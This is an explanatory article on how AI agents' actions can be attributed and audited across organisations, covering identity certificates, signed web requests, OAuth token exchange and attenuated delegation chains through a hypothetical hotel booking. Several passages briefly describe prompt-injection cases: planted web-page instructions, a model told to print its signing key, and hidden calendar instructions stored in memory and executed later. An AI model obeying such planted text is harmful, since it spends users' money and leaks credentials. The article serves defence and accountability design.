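# Responsibility anchors for AI agents: how actions stay traceable as agents move between systems

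## What is a responsibility anchor, and why do AI agents need one?

A responsibility anchor is a control that keeps an AI agent's actions traceable, auditable and attributable as the agent works across systems. An anchor can be technical, such as a signed record of every purchase, or procedural, such as a rule that a named manager must approve any payment above a limit. The term comes from *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology's report on a workshop the American think tank held in Washington.

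An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps and act through tools with limited human supervision. In law, an agent is someone who can make agreements that bind another person. In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, Tang and Saadé (2026) warn against confusing the two meanings, because it is unsettled whether the law of agency can govern software.

### Alice's trip

Suppose Alice has to attend a conference in Lisbon. She asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel for 10 to 12 March, at no more than 200 euros a night. Alice is the principal, the person the agent acts for. Her employer, which configured the agent and runs it, is the deployer.

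The agent reads Alice's calendar, searches for flights and buys one. Each step is a tool call, in which the model produces a structured request and ordinary software around the model runs it against a calendar, a search service or an airline's website. For the hotel, Alice's agent uses a handoff, passing the task to a travel company's booking agent along with the dates, the price limit and Alice's payment details. The booking agent picks a hotel and sends a reservation request to the hotel's system. The hotel is the relying party, because it must decide whether to trust the request.

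A week later Alice finds a charge on her card for four non-refundable nights at 340 euros each, an order that nobody typed. Her own agent may have garbled the dates in the handoff, or the booking agent may have dropped the price limit. The booking agent may also have read a web page containing planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Or Alice may have sent a second message extending her stay and forgotten about it.

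### Why the log shows only Alice

When the hotel looks up the reservation, it finds Alice's name, her card and a time. Most online services would find much the same, because current log-in and logging practices are based on the assumption that an identifiable human carries out each action, as the Institute for Security and Technology reports from its workshop. In what Tang and Saadé call account-centric identity, a user logs in and the service ties whatever follows to that user's account, network address or session.

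When Alice's account does something, we infer that Alice did it. This inference has usually been sound because whoever typed the password was probably still at the keyboard a minute later. It fails with an agent, which may log in once and then carry out thousands of actions over hours or days, some while Alice is asleep. The agent may also start other agents or call on other companies' agents. It often works with Alice's own credentials, and then, according to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), no one can tell its actions from hers in any downstream log. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) calls this impersonation and argues for delegation instead, where the agent would prove what Alice allowed it to do while remaining visibly distinct from her.

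Scripts and scheduled jobs have acted under people's accounts for decades without widespread alarm. Tang and Saadé explain that a script is usually bounded and deterministic and has a clear owner. An investigator who finds the script can work out what it would have done. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so an investigator learns much less from knowing its owner. South adds a difference in how users give permission. A click on a "reserve" button is a clear grant of permission that a service can record. Alice's one-sentence request has to be interpreted by the agent, and people could easily argue afterwards about whether "a hotel for 10 to 12 March" covers the night of the 12th.

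The repair is not especially hard within a single platform. *Agentic audit log events*, from GitHub, a site where programmers store and change code, describes a log entry with one field that marks the actor as an AI agent, another that identifies the agent's session, and a third that identifies the person who started it. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief observes that most agents in large companies still operate within one such platform, under its access controls, which makes the problem seem manageable to security teams. The article's concern is an agent that one company delegates, a second company's platform runs, and a third company has to deal with. Alice's hotel is in the third company's position and can't see her employer's log, however good that log may be.

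Nor can the hotel count on the agent to announce itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found no documented practice of disclosure by default for 21 of them. (An undocumented practice may still exist, so 21 is an upper bound on the agents that stay silent by default.)

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for calls that pass every log-in check but that nobody can connect to a task a human authorised. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. This suggests that complete tracing is the exception. The paper also infers that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack a working accountability function. That inference is too strong, because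 the survey counted organisations rather than deployments, and a company that can trace its agents in nine environments out of ten would still be in the other 72%.

### Where the term comes from

The workshop account appeared on 19 December 2025. The participants, who included lawyers, former officials, technologists and researchers, disagreed about how fast agents were changing things but agreed that the ability to tell who is acting, and for whom, is very limited. They warned of a growing "traceability crisis", in which agents act without a stable identity, a lasting record of origin or a clear organisation behind them.

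"Several participants", in the words of the Institute for Security and Technology, wanted developers to build responsibility anchors into agents, and they named three parts:

- credible identity markers, that is, checkable signs of which agent is acting and who runs it;
- auditable chains of custody, records of who held, changed or passed on a piece of work;
- defensible assurance mechanisms that travel with the agent, so that evidence about its fitness is available wherever it turns up.

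The account then defines the anchors as technical or procedural controls that keep what an agent does "traceable, auditable, and attributable" while it deals with other systems. The phrase began as a suggestion from part of a closed meeting and has no fixed meaning elsewhere. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, use it for a person or an organisational role with formal authority to accept the remaining risk of a software change. The workshop's anchors are instead controls that help an investigator find the person responsible.

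The think tank's white paper, by Tang and Saadé, followed in April 2026. Microsoft, which sells its own agents, funded the paper, though Tang and Saadé take sole responsibility for the analysis. The paper draws on interviews, workshops and a literature review, so it offers informed opinion and no measurements of its own. Tang and Saadé recommend mechanisms that follow an agent's identity and actions across time and systems and that record provenance, authorisation scope and execution context. In Alice's case, provenance would cover where the booking agent came from and who had configured it, authorisation scope would include the 200-euro limit, and execution context would include the platform and the tools the agent used. The aim is to let investigators reconstruct how authority and decisions moved through a system, as well as the outcome. Tang and Saadé treat what a successful attribution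 then makes possible, in court or in an insurance claim, as a separate problem.

The white paper's "authorisation scope" covers what Alice had permitted. The workshop's three parts have no separate item for this, so someone could know which agent acted and have a full record of its work without knowing what she had authorised.

A second gap is what happens when several agents from different developers interact. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *From Capability to Trust* (2026), an interview published with the white paper, Tang concedes that the paper does not explore this in depth and that errors become harder to trace in such interactions. Similarly, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project on agents within enterprises and leaves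 external agents from untrusted sources for later. Even a trip as modest as Alice's involves interactions that neither paper covers in depth.

### Four questions for an investigator

Someone who wants to find out what went wrong with the hotel needs answers to four questions.

1. Which agent acted?
2. By whose authority did it act?
3. What exactly did it do?
4. Why should anyone believe the answers?

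Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If the hotel establishes that the travel company's booking agent sent the reservation, it still doesn't know whether Alice, her employer or an intruder was behind the request. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical network log in which an intruding agent identifies itself as a version of Claude, Anthropic's model. That name alone does not show that Anthropic is to blame, and a court cannot begin to consider negligence until someone connects the agent to the human who sent it.

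Proof that an action was authorised doesn't necessarily show which agent took it. A document may prove that Alice authorised hotel bookings up to 200 euros a night without showing which of the two agents spent the money, or which of the fifty copies of the booking agent running that afternoon. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends identifiers that distinguish individual running instances, since the name of a model or product is too coarse.

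Now suppose the agent and the authority are both known, but the travel company's log says only "reservation sent, 14:02". Without the number of nights and the price, nobody can decide whether the agent broke Alice's limit. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. The paper argues that "undecidable" is a third verdict, alongside "complied" and "violated", and that a single field missing from the log's format can make a whole class of rules uncheckable, however many events the log contains.

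Knowing exactly what an agent did is not enough to identify who is responsible for it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) points out that one could observe an anonymous agent perfectly and still have no defendant. According to Chocron and Gressel's *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), victims of scams or harassment by agents can often see the harm but cannot identify the account behind it.

The fourth question is about the answers to the other three. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* notes that the party whose behaviour is in question usually writes, stores and displays the log. Suppose the employer's log shows that Alice's agent requested two nights, while the travel company's log shows that it requested four. Each company has a reason to prefer its own version. Both logs may be complete, detailed and full of names, but the investigator still can't tell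 from them which is correct.

Nian and colleagues use three terms to explain the purpose of these questions. Accountability, the goal, means that someone can determine whether a system complied with the rules and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability means that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing means reconstructing events from that evidence and judging them. Auditability has to be in place before anything goes wrong, because auditing afterwards cannot create a record that the booking agent never made. Nian and colleagues list five questions because they count the context of an action and its compliance with policy separately. They argue that any of the five can fail while the rest appear to hold, and that without trustworthy evidence none of the other answers is worth much.

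Assigning responsibility in advance reduces the tracing that a dispute requires but does not eliminate it. Some workshop participants favoured strict liability of this kind, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends attaching accountability to roles beforehand, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive actor afterwards. If the employer's contract makes the travel company liable for booking errors, nobody has to settle what the software "intended". But that clause applies only if the mistake was a booking error, which depends on whether the instruction to book four nights came from Alice's agent or arose after the handoff.

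### Logs, hashes, signatures, certificates and tokens

The controls that address the fourth question draw on a small stock of tools, most of them from cryptography.

A **log** is a list of entries that software writes as events happen. Each entry typically includes a time, an account and an action. By default, a log is an ordinary file or database table that an administrator can edit without leaving a trace.

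A **hash** is a short, fixed-length string that a public formula computes from a piece of data. The same handoff message always produces the same hash, but changing "2 nights" to "4 nights" produces a completely different one. If the formula is sound, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second message with the same hash as the first. So if the employer gives Alice the hash on the day the handoff message goes out, she can tell if the employer later presents a different message, but she can't tell from the hash who changed it.

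A **digital signature** lets anyone check that a particular private key signed exactly this message. The signer uses the private key, which stays secret, to compute the signature, and others check it with a linked public key that anyone may have. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs each request it sends to a website, and the website can check the signature against a public key that OpenAI has published. A successful check confirms that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but it doesn't identify the customer who was using it.

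A public key is just a long number, so the hotel needs a reason to connect it with the travel company. A **certificate** is a statement, signed by an issuer the hotel already trusts, that the key belongs to that company. The hotel then has to trust only one issuer instead of investigating every company that sends it a booking.

A **token** is a signed, usually short-lived data object that a service reads to determine what the holder may do. Alice's agent might carry one that permits hotel reservations up to 200 euros a night and expires on Friday. Booth and colleagues identify OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing tokens, as the main way to authorise agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between AI models and outside services. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, so a thief who copies one can use it until it expires.

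A signature makes a statement hard to disown, which security engineers call non-repudiation, but none of these tools establishes that the statement is true. If the travel company's software orders four nights and writes "2 nights" in its log, the signature on that entry will still be valid. The company would find it hard to deny writing "2 nights", and the investigator could compare that entry with the hotel's own record of four. Booth and colleagues list non-repudiation among their open questions for agents, together with the problem of binding an agent's action to a human's authorisation.

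## How can an agent show which agent it is and who runs it?

Before the travel company can vouch for its booking agent, it has to decide what counts as one agent. "The agent booked four nights" might refer to the AI model, the product the company built on it, the copy that handled Alice's request, or just the company. An identifier has to name one of these, and the choice affects what an investigator can find out later.

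### What the identifier should name

| The identifier names | In Alice's case | What an investigator can find | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | A model that many unrelated companies use | The model's developer and known weaknesses | Which company ran it |
| The configured product | The booking agent, version 3 | Its instructions and tools, and whether other customers lost their price limits too | Which copy served Alice |
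| The running instance | The copy that received Alice's handoff | The message it received, the pages it read and the order it sent | Who must pay, unless someone has linked the copy to a company |
| The deployer | The travel company | Whom to call, and who holds the logs | Which of the company's agents went wrong |

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made an early case for identifying individual instances. They define an instance as one context window (the text a model has in view) together with the user who began it, which is roughly one chat session. The same product can behave quite differently in two sessions because one user gave it odd instructions or an attacker planted some. The paper compares instance IDs to aircraft tail numbers. A tail number identifies one particular Boeing 747, so an inspector can look up that aircraft's maintenance history as well as facts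 about 747s in general.

An ID in this scheme has a unique identifier, half of it for the system and half for the instance, and a set of attributes. The attributes can be anything useful to someone dealing with the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that deployers start with a system card (a published description of the system and its tests), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that this one started or that started it. The related IDs would matter if the booking agent launched a helper to compare prices and the helper read a page with planted instructions. An investigator who found the helper's ID in a website's log could trace it to the booking agent.

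Sessions are harder to count than aeroplanes. If the travel company reloads Alice's saved session the next day, Chan and colleagues would keep the old ID, because the earlier conversation still shapes what the agent does. If someone has the model regenerate an answer and then continues from both versions, each branch gets a new ID linked to the common ancestor. Further training on new data changes the system half of the identifier. A user can also break the links by pasting an old conversation into a new session, and Chan and colleagues concede that catching this might require deployers to compare their users' inputs.

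An ID is of little use if anyone can copy it. An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the hotel, forge one in the travel company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. An encrypted connection protects against alteration, and the deployer's signature protects against forgery. Misuse of a genuine ID is harder to prevent because the ID itself is authentic. Most of the mechanisms below prevent it by requiring the agent's software to prove, with each connection or request, that it holds a private key.

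Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, mainly for agents that move money or contact people, and wanted services to keep admitting agents without IDs. The schemes that have followed are partial, and each has its own issuer and its own definition of an agent.

### Certificates for running software

Companies that run thousands of programs already have to tell them apart. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as another workload, the industry's word for a running program, and proposes identifying it with the standards that companies already use. Its six authors work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. The text is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. According to the IETF's record, a working group has adopted the draft. Adoption commits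 the group to working on the text but doesn't make it a standard.

The draft builds on SPIFFE, a widely deployed framework for naming workloads, which the open-source program SPIRE implements. The travel company would run an identity service for its own trust domain, meaning the systems that rely on that service. When a copy of the booking agent starts, the service gathers evidence about it, such as where it is running, its configuration and whether its software matches the expected version. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs such evidence, is a strong form of this check. If the evidence satisfies the company's policy, the service issues a short-lived certificate that ties a key to the agent's identifier. The identifier consists of the trust domain's name and a path, something like "travel company / booking agent / copy 31". The company could also end the path at "booking agent"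 and leave out the individual copy.

A system that receives a connection checks that the certificate comes from a trust domain it accepts and has not expired, and that the caller holds the matching private key. Kasselman and colleagues present short certificate lifetimes as an alternative to revocation. If copy 31 misbehaves, the company stops renewing its certificate and waits for the current one to expire.

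The identity is easier to use within the travel company than with the hotel, which first has to obtain the company's public keys and decide to trust its identity service. Large websites also often receive traffic through proxies that end one encrypted connection and open another, so the certificate that the agent presented on the first connection doesn't carry over to the second. Kasselman and colleagues therefore also describe signatures on individual messages, which a proxy can pass along intact.

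IDPro's *Assembly Required*, by one of the draft's authors, argues that the industry has the standards it needs but has not put them together, which it calls an "assembly gap". Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, disagrees. SPIFFE requires an administrator to set up identities, and OAuth requires software to register in advance, but an agent may start on demand and vanish a few minutes later. According to Sweeney, no standard lets such an agent acquire an identity without prior setup, and several dozen individual drafts now address some part of agent identity or delegation. Sweeney is proposing one of those drafts and so has a reason to find gaps. Still, the objection seems right for an agent that Alice starts on her own laptop, where there is no administrator. It applies less to the travel company, which employs administrators.

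### A working example: Claude Tag

Anthropic uses identifiers in the same working group's format in Claude Tag, a public beta through which a company's staff give Claude tasks in Slack, a workplace chat service. Suppose Alice's employer uses it and Alice types her request in the travel channel. When Claude needs the employer's expense system, Anthropic issues a signed token for that destination. Anthropic's *Federated cloud access* lists five things that the receiving system must check:

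- the signature;
- the issuer, which is Anthropic;
- the audience, meaning the destination that the token is for;
- the expiry time;
- the subject, which combines the employer's ID with the agent's.

The check on a token's subject is easy to overlook. Anthropic is the issuer for every Claude Tag customer, so a token that belongs to a different company can pass the other four checks. Anthropic's *Identity token reference* warns engineers that standard software libraries will not check the subject for them.

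A token lasts ten minutes, and nobody can revoke it before then. If the employer's system is on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, the token is exchanged for a temporary AWS credential that lasts an hour. So a credential issued before an administrator removes the connection can keep working afterward.

Each agent in Claude Tag belongs to one Slack channel. All tasks in the travel channel therefore carry the same agent ID, and the token contains nothing about the person who requested the task. An investigator would learn that the travel channel's agent had acted, but would have to search Slack to identify Alice. The hotel would learn nothing from the token, because Anthropic sends it only to systems the customer has connected.

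A draft published through the IETF (2026) would let outside organisations recognise agents from a platform of this kind. The platform would give each agent an identifier that it never reuses, and would sign statements about the agent with keys published for each customer. Once the hotel trusted a customer's keys, it could accept that customer's new agents without registering each one. But the draft covers only agents acting on their own behalf, so it excludes an agent that books for Alice.

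### Signed web requests

A public website can't arrange trust with every caller in advance. Traditionally it has relied on the user-agent string, a line of text the program's maker writes to name it, but any other program can copy that text. Web Bot Auth, another IETF effort, adds a signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a protocol that works as follows.

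1. The agent's platform publishes its public keys in a directory at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. The platform's software signs each outgoing request with the private key and adds a header that names the domain.
3. The website reads the header, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* reproduces a real request from OpenAI's agent. One of its headers names the ChatGPT domain. The signature covers the website's host name, the path and the type of request, so a signature copied onto a request for a different page would fail the check. The signature expired exactly an hour after it was created.

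The hotel needs no earlier relationship with the platform, so this marker crosses organisational boundaries more easily than a workload certificate. However, the hotel learns only which platform sent the request, not whose task it was. This is true of ChatGPT Agent's signature and of the "signed agents" category in Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, where end users direct the agent and the platform signs its requests. Identifying only the platform also makes revocation less precise. A platform can remove a key from its directory, but if that key signs for all its customers, removing it cuts off every one of them. A website can block requests sooner, but it may also know only which platform sent them.

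Google began signing some of its automated traffic in June 2026, following OpenAI and Shopify, according to CHEQ, which sells bot-detection software. TechWyse reports that Google still recommends checking network addresses and user-agent strings while it phases in the signatures. The text of the signing protocol, by Meunier and Major, is still a draft. specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* says the working group adopted the protocol as its first document in September 2026.

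### Agent cards and portable credentials

Web Bot Auth helps the hotel find out who is calling. Before the handoff, Alice's agent also has to choose a booking agent and find out who runs it. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for passing tasks between agents, uses agent cards for this. A card is a machine-readable file that a company publishes at a standard address on its website, listing what its agent can do. The company can sign the card so that Alice's agent can check whose key signed it and whether anyone has altered it since.

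Any organisation can read the card, but all fifty copies of the booking agent share it. The company can withdraw a card by replacing it, although an agent that saved the old version may keep using it. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls the card's contents self-declared descriptions, and the company's signature does not make them true.

Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) and verifiable credentials separate an agent's name from other people's statements about it. The holder of a DID can create it without asking a platform, and controls the key linked to it. A verifiable credential is a signed statement that someone else makes about the DID. The travel company could create a DID for its booking agent and ask a hotel trade association for a credential stating that the DID belongs to an accredited agency. The hotel would check that the agent holds the DID's key and that the association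 signed the credential. It would also check whether the association had withdrawn the credential, typically by consulting a status list that the association publishes.

The company could then move its agent to a different cloud provider and keep both the DID and the credential. But the hotel still needs a reason to trust the association. Without a credential from an issuer the hotel trusts, a DID shows only that the same key holder has returned, and anyone can quickly create a thousand DIDs.

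Zou and colleagues argue in *InterSAGE* that existing schemes each bind only one thing. SPIFFE binds a key to a running workload, OAuth identifies a client application, and a DID identifies the holder of a key. They propose an identity card with separate signatures for the developer, the code package, the operator and the deployment context, so an intruder who took over the travel company's systems could not present different code as the developer's. The card would give Alice's investigator most of what the table at the start of this section lists, in one document. But *InterSAGE* is a positioning paper that leaves performance tests for later, so it offers no evidence on how much overhead four sets of signatures would add to every handoff.

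### Why should the hotel believe the marker?

If the language model could read the booking agent's private key, an attacker could plant an instruction on a web page telling the model to print the key, then use it to sign as the booking agent. Kasselman and colleagues therefore forbid giving the model access to the agent's credentials. Anthropic's *Agent identity* shows one way to follow this rule. A proxy attaches the credential as a request leaves the model's working environment, so neither the model nor the code it runs receives it. This protects the key from theft, but a misled model can still send a bad request, and the proxy will attach a genuine credential if the administrator's rules allow the request.

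The key also has to be traceable to someone who is accountable for the agent. In Web Bot Auth, it leads to a domain name, which may belong to a well-known company or to someone who has just registered it. In a paper summarised by Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, Idemia, which sells identity technology, argues that an agent must be provably bound to a verified person or legal entity. The binding need not be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that an ID could name the deployer publicly but reveal the user's identity only to the authorities.

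Finally, someone has to keep the records up to date. Chan and colleagues report that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. An ID linked to that card would have been authentic but inaccurate. Claude Tag has a smaller version of this problem. If someone deletes and recreates a Slack channel, the new channel's agent gets a new ID, and a system that admits only listed agents will reject it until an engineer edits the list.

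Biometric Update reports that Estonia intends to assign digital identities to AI agents and, citing the South China Morning Post, that China has announced a unified identity management framework for all agents. The framework is part of China's first national standard on connecting agents, which has seven parts and is meant to secure interaction across domains.

A national register could give relying parties one place to look, where the private schemes require them to know each platform or company. How much it would help Alice depends on details that the reported outlines leave open. An entry might stand for a product, an instance or an operator, and a hotel in Lisbon might or might not be able to consult a register in Beijing. (The registry proposed in the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) is something else. It would list the field names that operators may use to describe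 their agents, and no agents.)

### How long should an identity last?

According to The Cipher Brief, Anthropic's security guide for companies that deploy agents recommends giving every instance a unique, cryptographically rooted identifier that persists through the instance's lifecycle, appears in logs and access requests, and can be rotated and revoked. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), which announced the guide, makes the general point about cryptographic identity. The public part of Claude Tag's token seems less specific than the guide recommends, because its agent ID covers a whole Slack channel even though Claude works in a separate environment for each thread. The token may include more detail for Anthropic's own audits, but Anthropic tells customers to ignore any field it hasn't documented.

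Unmitigated Risk's *From Persistent to Ephemeral*, by contrast, calls for new credentials for every task. It describes an attack in which an agent reads a calendar entry containing hidden instructions, stores them in memory, and carries them out days later when the user says "thank you". An agent that began each task with a clean session and a new identity would not retain those instructions.

These positions differ less than they seem to. Kasselman and colleagues keep an agent's identifier stable while its credentials expire and renew, so a lasting identifier does not require long-lived credentials. If each instance of an agent exists for only one task, giving it one identifier for its whole life also means using a new identifier for each task.

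The number of agents is a more awkward constraint. According to a Microsoft design note, setting up a full user identity for an agent takes 10 to 15 minutes and counts against a default limit of 300,000 directory entries. That suits an agent that runs for days, but one that helps Alice for five minutes would finish before its account was ready. If 100,000 employees each started three sessions in a day, they would use up the limit unless someone kept deleting old entries. Automatically issued certificates scale better, but the travel company then has to record which copy held which identifier so that people can still tell what "copy 31" refers to after it shuts down.

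### A valid identity and a bad booking

Even if the signature and certificate correctly lead the hotel to copy 31 of the travel company's booking agent, the order it received for four nights at 340 euros is still wrong. Copy 31's signature remains valid even if the agent has read a planted instruction. *Web Bot Auth* (2026), published by Prosopo, a company that sells bot protection, concludes that signed agents "solve identity, not intent". The marker also doesn't show that Alice allowed the purchase, because that depends on the authority she delegated.

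A marker can also mislead about who was involved. Chan and colleagues point out that people could lend their IDs, or use an identified agent to buy something for someone the seller would have refused, as adults buy alcohol for minors. If an attacker ran an agent under somebody else's ID, that person might lack the expertise to show where the system had failed. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

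A verified signature lets the hotel act on bad experiences with an agent. Akamai, which runs security services for websites, lets its customers allow, challenge, delay or block traffic that carries one. If several hotels report the same instance, the travel company can find it and shut it down. But blocking copy 31 achieves little if its operator can start copy 32 under a new name a minute later. For a block to have a lasting effect, the operator's own name has to be harder to replace than the agent's.

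## How does a person's authority pass from one agent to the next?

Suppose the hotel has checked copy 31's certificate and knows that the travel company runs it. Alice gave her instructions to her employer's agent, so the hotel still needs evidence that her permission reached the booking agent and covered four nights at 340 euros.

This evidence usually comes in a token issued by a service called an authorisation server. Alice's employer would probably already run one to handle staff log-ins. How much the hotel can learn from the token depends on whom the server names in it.

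### Acting as Alice or acting for Alice

Jones's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020) distinguishes impersonation from delegation by the names in the token. An impersonation token names only Alice, while a delegation token names both Alice and the agent acting for her.

Token exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693, is a procedure for trading one token for another. Alice's agent sends the authorisation server a subject token, which represents Alice, and an actor token, which represents the agent. The server checks both tokens and can issue a new one that names Alice and the agent. If the agent sends only the subject token, the server has no actor to name, so the agent can only impersonate Alice. Even when the agent sends both, the standard lets the server's operator choose to issue a token that names only Alice.

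A subject token can also state in advance who may act for Alice, in a field called "may_act". If the field names her employer's trip agent, the server can reject any other agent that presents Alice's token and asks to act for her. The standard allows this check but doesn't require it.

### A token after two handoffs

Alice's authority passes first to the trip agent and then to the booking agent. A token issued after the second step might look like this:

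```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
  "aud": "https://reservations.hotel.example",
  "exp": 1771236000,
  "sub": "alice@employer.example",
  "scope": "hotel:reserve",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://booking-agent.travel.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://trip-agent.employer.example"
    }
  }
}
```

The first three lines give the issuer, the system the token is for, and the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The "sub" line names Alice, and "scope" lists what the holder may do. The outer "act" entry identifies the current actor, the booking agent. The inner entry identifies the trip agent, which acted before it. A third handoff would push both entries one level deeper.

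An investigator can read the whole path from this token, but the hotel is not allowed to use all of it when deciding whether to grant access. Under the IETF standard, the hotel must consider only the top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". If the hotel had barred the trip agent last month after a run of false bookings, it still could not refuse this request just because the trip agent appears in the inner entry.

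After the exchange, the new token is also largely independent of the old one. If Alice withdraws her permission from the trip agent, the booking agent's token may keep working until it expires. Jones leaves it to each implementation to pass cancellations along.

### What the nested names leave out

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that "act" lacks both the limits that applied at each handoff and any confirmation from the agent that delegated the work. The token above permits hotel reservations, but it doesn't show whether the trip agent passed on a limit of 200 euros a night that later disappeared. The authorisation server writes the nested names on its own, so the trip agent leaves no independent evidence that it handed over the booking. The draft's introduction adds that neither "act" nor the existing method for moving tokens between companies offers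 a way to pause a handoff and ask Alice.

To remedy this, the draft adds a second field, "delegation_chain", beside "act" in the token. It lists one record for each handoff between agents, newest first. The record for Alice's hotel would contain the following.

| Field | Status | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| delegator_id | Required | An identifier for the trip agent that leads to its public key |
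| delegatee_id | Required | The same for the booking agent |
| delegation_timestamp | Required | The time of the authorised handoff |
| scope | Optional | The permission passed on, such as "hotel:reserve" |
| delegated_policy | Optional | Machine-readable limits: two nights, 200 euros a night |
| operation_summary | Optional | "Reserve a hotel in Lisbon, 10 to 12 March" |
| root_evidence_ref | Depends on the deployment | A reference to the record of Alice's original consent |
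| delegator_signature | Recommended | The trip agent's signature over the fields above |
| as_signature | Required | The authorisation server's signature over the same fields |

When a handoff requires both signatures, an intruder who takes over the server can't forge one without also obtaining the trip agent's key. The trip agent's operator would also find it hard to deny a handoff that its agent signed. This protection is strongest when different organisations hold the two keys. But Alice's employer runs both the server and the trip agent, so in a dispute with the travel company, both signatures would come from the employer's side.

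When the booking agent presents its token, the hotel checks the server's signature on every record and confirms that the agent that received authority in one record is the agent that passed it on in the next. The newest recipient must match the current actor in "act", and the permissions must never widen. Liu and colleagues also treat the entire chain as invalid if any agent in it has had its identity revoked. Earlier actors therefore affect access here, although they are not allowed to when they appear only in nested "act" entries.

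Most of the useful fields are optional. The smallest record the draft permits contains the two identifiers, the time, a summary and the server's signature. The limits then appear only in the scope of each token, and the hotel normally sees only the last token. This version leaves open both gaps the draft was meant to close.

In the draft's worked examples, the chain starts with the first handoff between agents, so Alice's own consent is also outside it. The record includes an identifier for her consent, in a format each deployment chooses. The identifier could be an entry number in the employer's audit log, which the hotel may be unable to look up.

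The authorisation server can address the third gap more directly by temporarily refusing a handoff and returning a link. Alice opens the link, sees which agent would receive her authority and for what, and approves or declines. If she approves, her agent repeats its request. Liu and colleagues recommend asking for approval when the agent is one she hasn't used before, for high-risk actions such as payments, and for handoffs to another organisation. Alice's hotel booking might meet all three conditions. A standing permission could spare her the interruption, but she would lose the chance to notice that "2 nights" had become "4 nights".

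Each record also adds 500 to 1,000 bytes to the token, so five handoffs could add up to 5 kilobytes. The token often has to travel in a web header, which is commonly limited to 8 kilobytes. The draft recommends a maximum of five handoffs and allows the token to carry a reference to a chain stored on the server.

It remains an individual proposal that no IETF working group has adopted. The IETF's document history shows one version, posted on 7 June 2026, and the draft expires on 8 December. In July the same engineers, from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, and another colleague published *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which combines delegation with policy, consent evidence and cross-domain identity.

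There are many competing proposals for passing authority between agents. At a meeting on 1 June, the IETF's OAuth group counted 32 agent-related drafts from the previous six months, seven of them about delegation, and discussed whether it was too early to combine them. The minutes record that Claude had evaluated the drafts. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers six profiles for preserving the delegation path, which vary in how much of it they disclose. The IETF draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) would instead standardise how the "act" claim appears across several kinds of token. A hotel can't reasonably be expected to support all of these, and it has little basis yet for choosing one.

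### From 1,500 euros to 400

Attenuation is the rule that permissions may shrink but never grow. Suppose Alice's employer allows 1,500 euros for the whole trip. She needs a hotel for two nights at up to 200 euros a night, so the trip agent passes on authority to spend 400 euros and adds her limit on the nightly price.

| | Trip agent's authority | Booking agent's authority | The disputed order |
|---|---|---|---|
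| Actions | Book flights, reserve hotels | Reserve hotels | Reserve a hotel |
| Total price | Up to 1,500 euros | Up to 400 euros | 1,360 euros |
| Price per night | No separate limit | Up to 200 euros | 340 euros |
| Expiry | Friday, 18:00 | Friday, 12:00 | |

Four nights at 340 euros cost 1,360 euros, which is within the trip budget, so the order would have passed if the trip agent had shared its own token. With the smaller authority, a hotel that checks the limits would refuse the order, whichever agent got the dates wrong.

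*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) turns this into exact rules. The draft, dated August 2026, is addressed to WIMSE, the IETF working group on identifying running software. It calls the token before a handoff the parent and the token after it the child. The child must allow only actions that the parent allows. Every limit in the parent must reappear in the child at the same level or a stricter one, because leaving a limit out would remove it. The child may add limits of its own, as the trip agent does with the nightly price, and it can't expire after its parent. If the hotel's software doesn't recognise a type of limit, it must refuse the action.

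The issuing software computes a child's authority as the overlap between the parent's authority and what the next agent requests. If the parent permits 1,500 euros and the booking agent requests 2,000, the child permits 1,500; if the agent requests 400, the child permits 400. In the draft's notation, C ≤ P for every child C and its parent P, where "≤" means "permits no more than".

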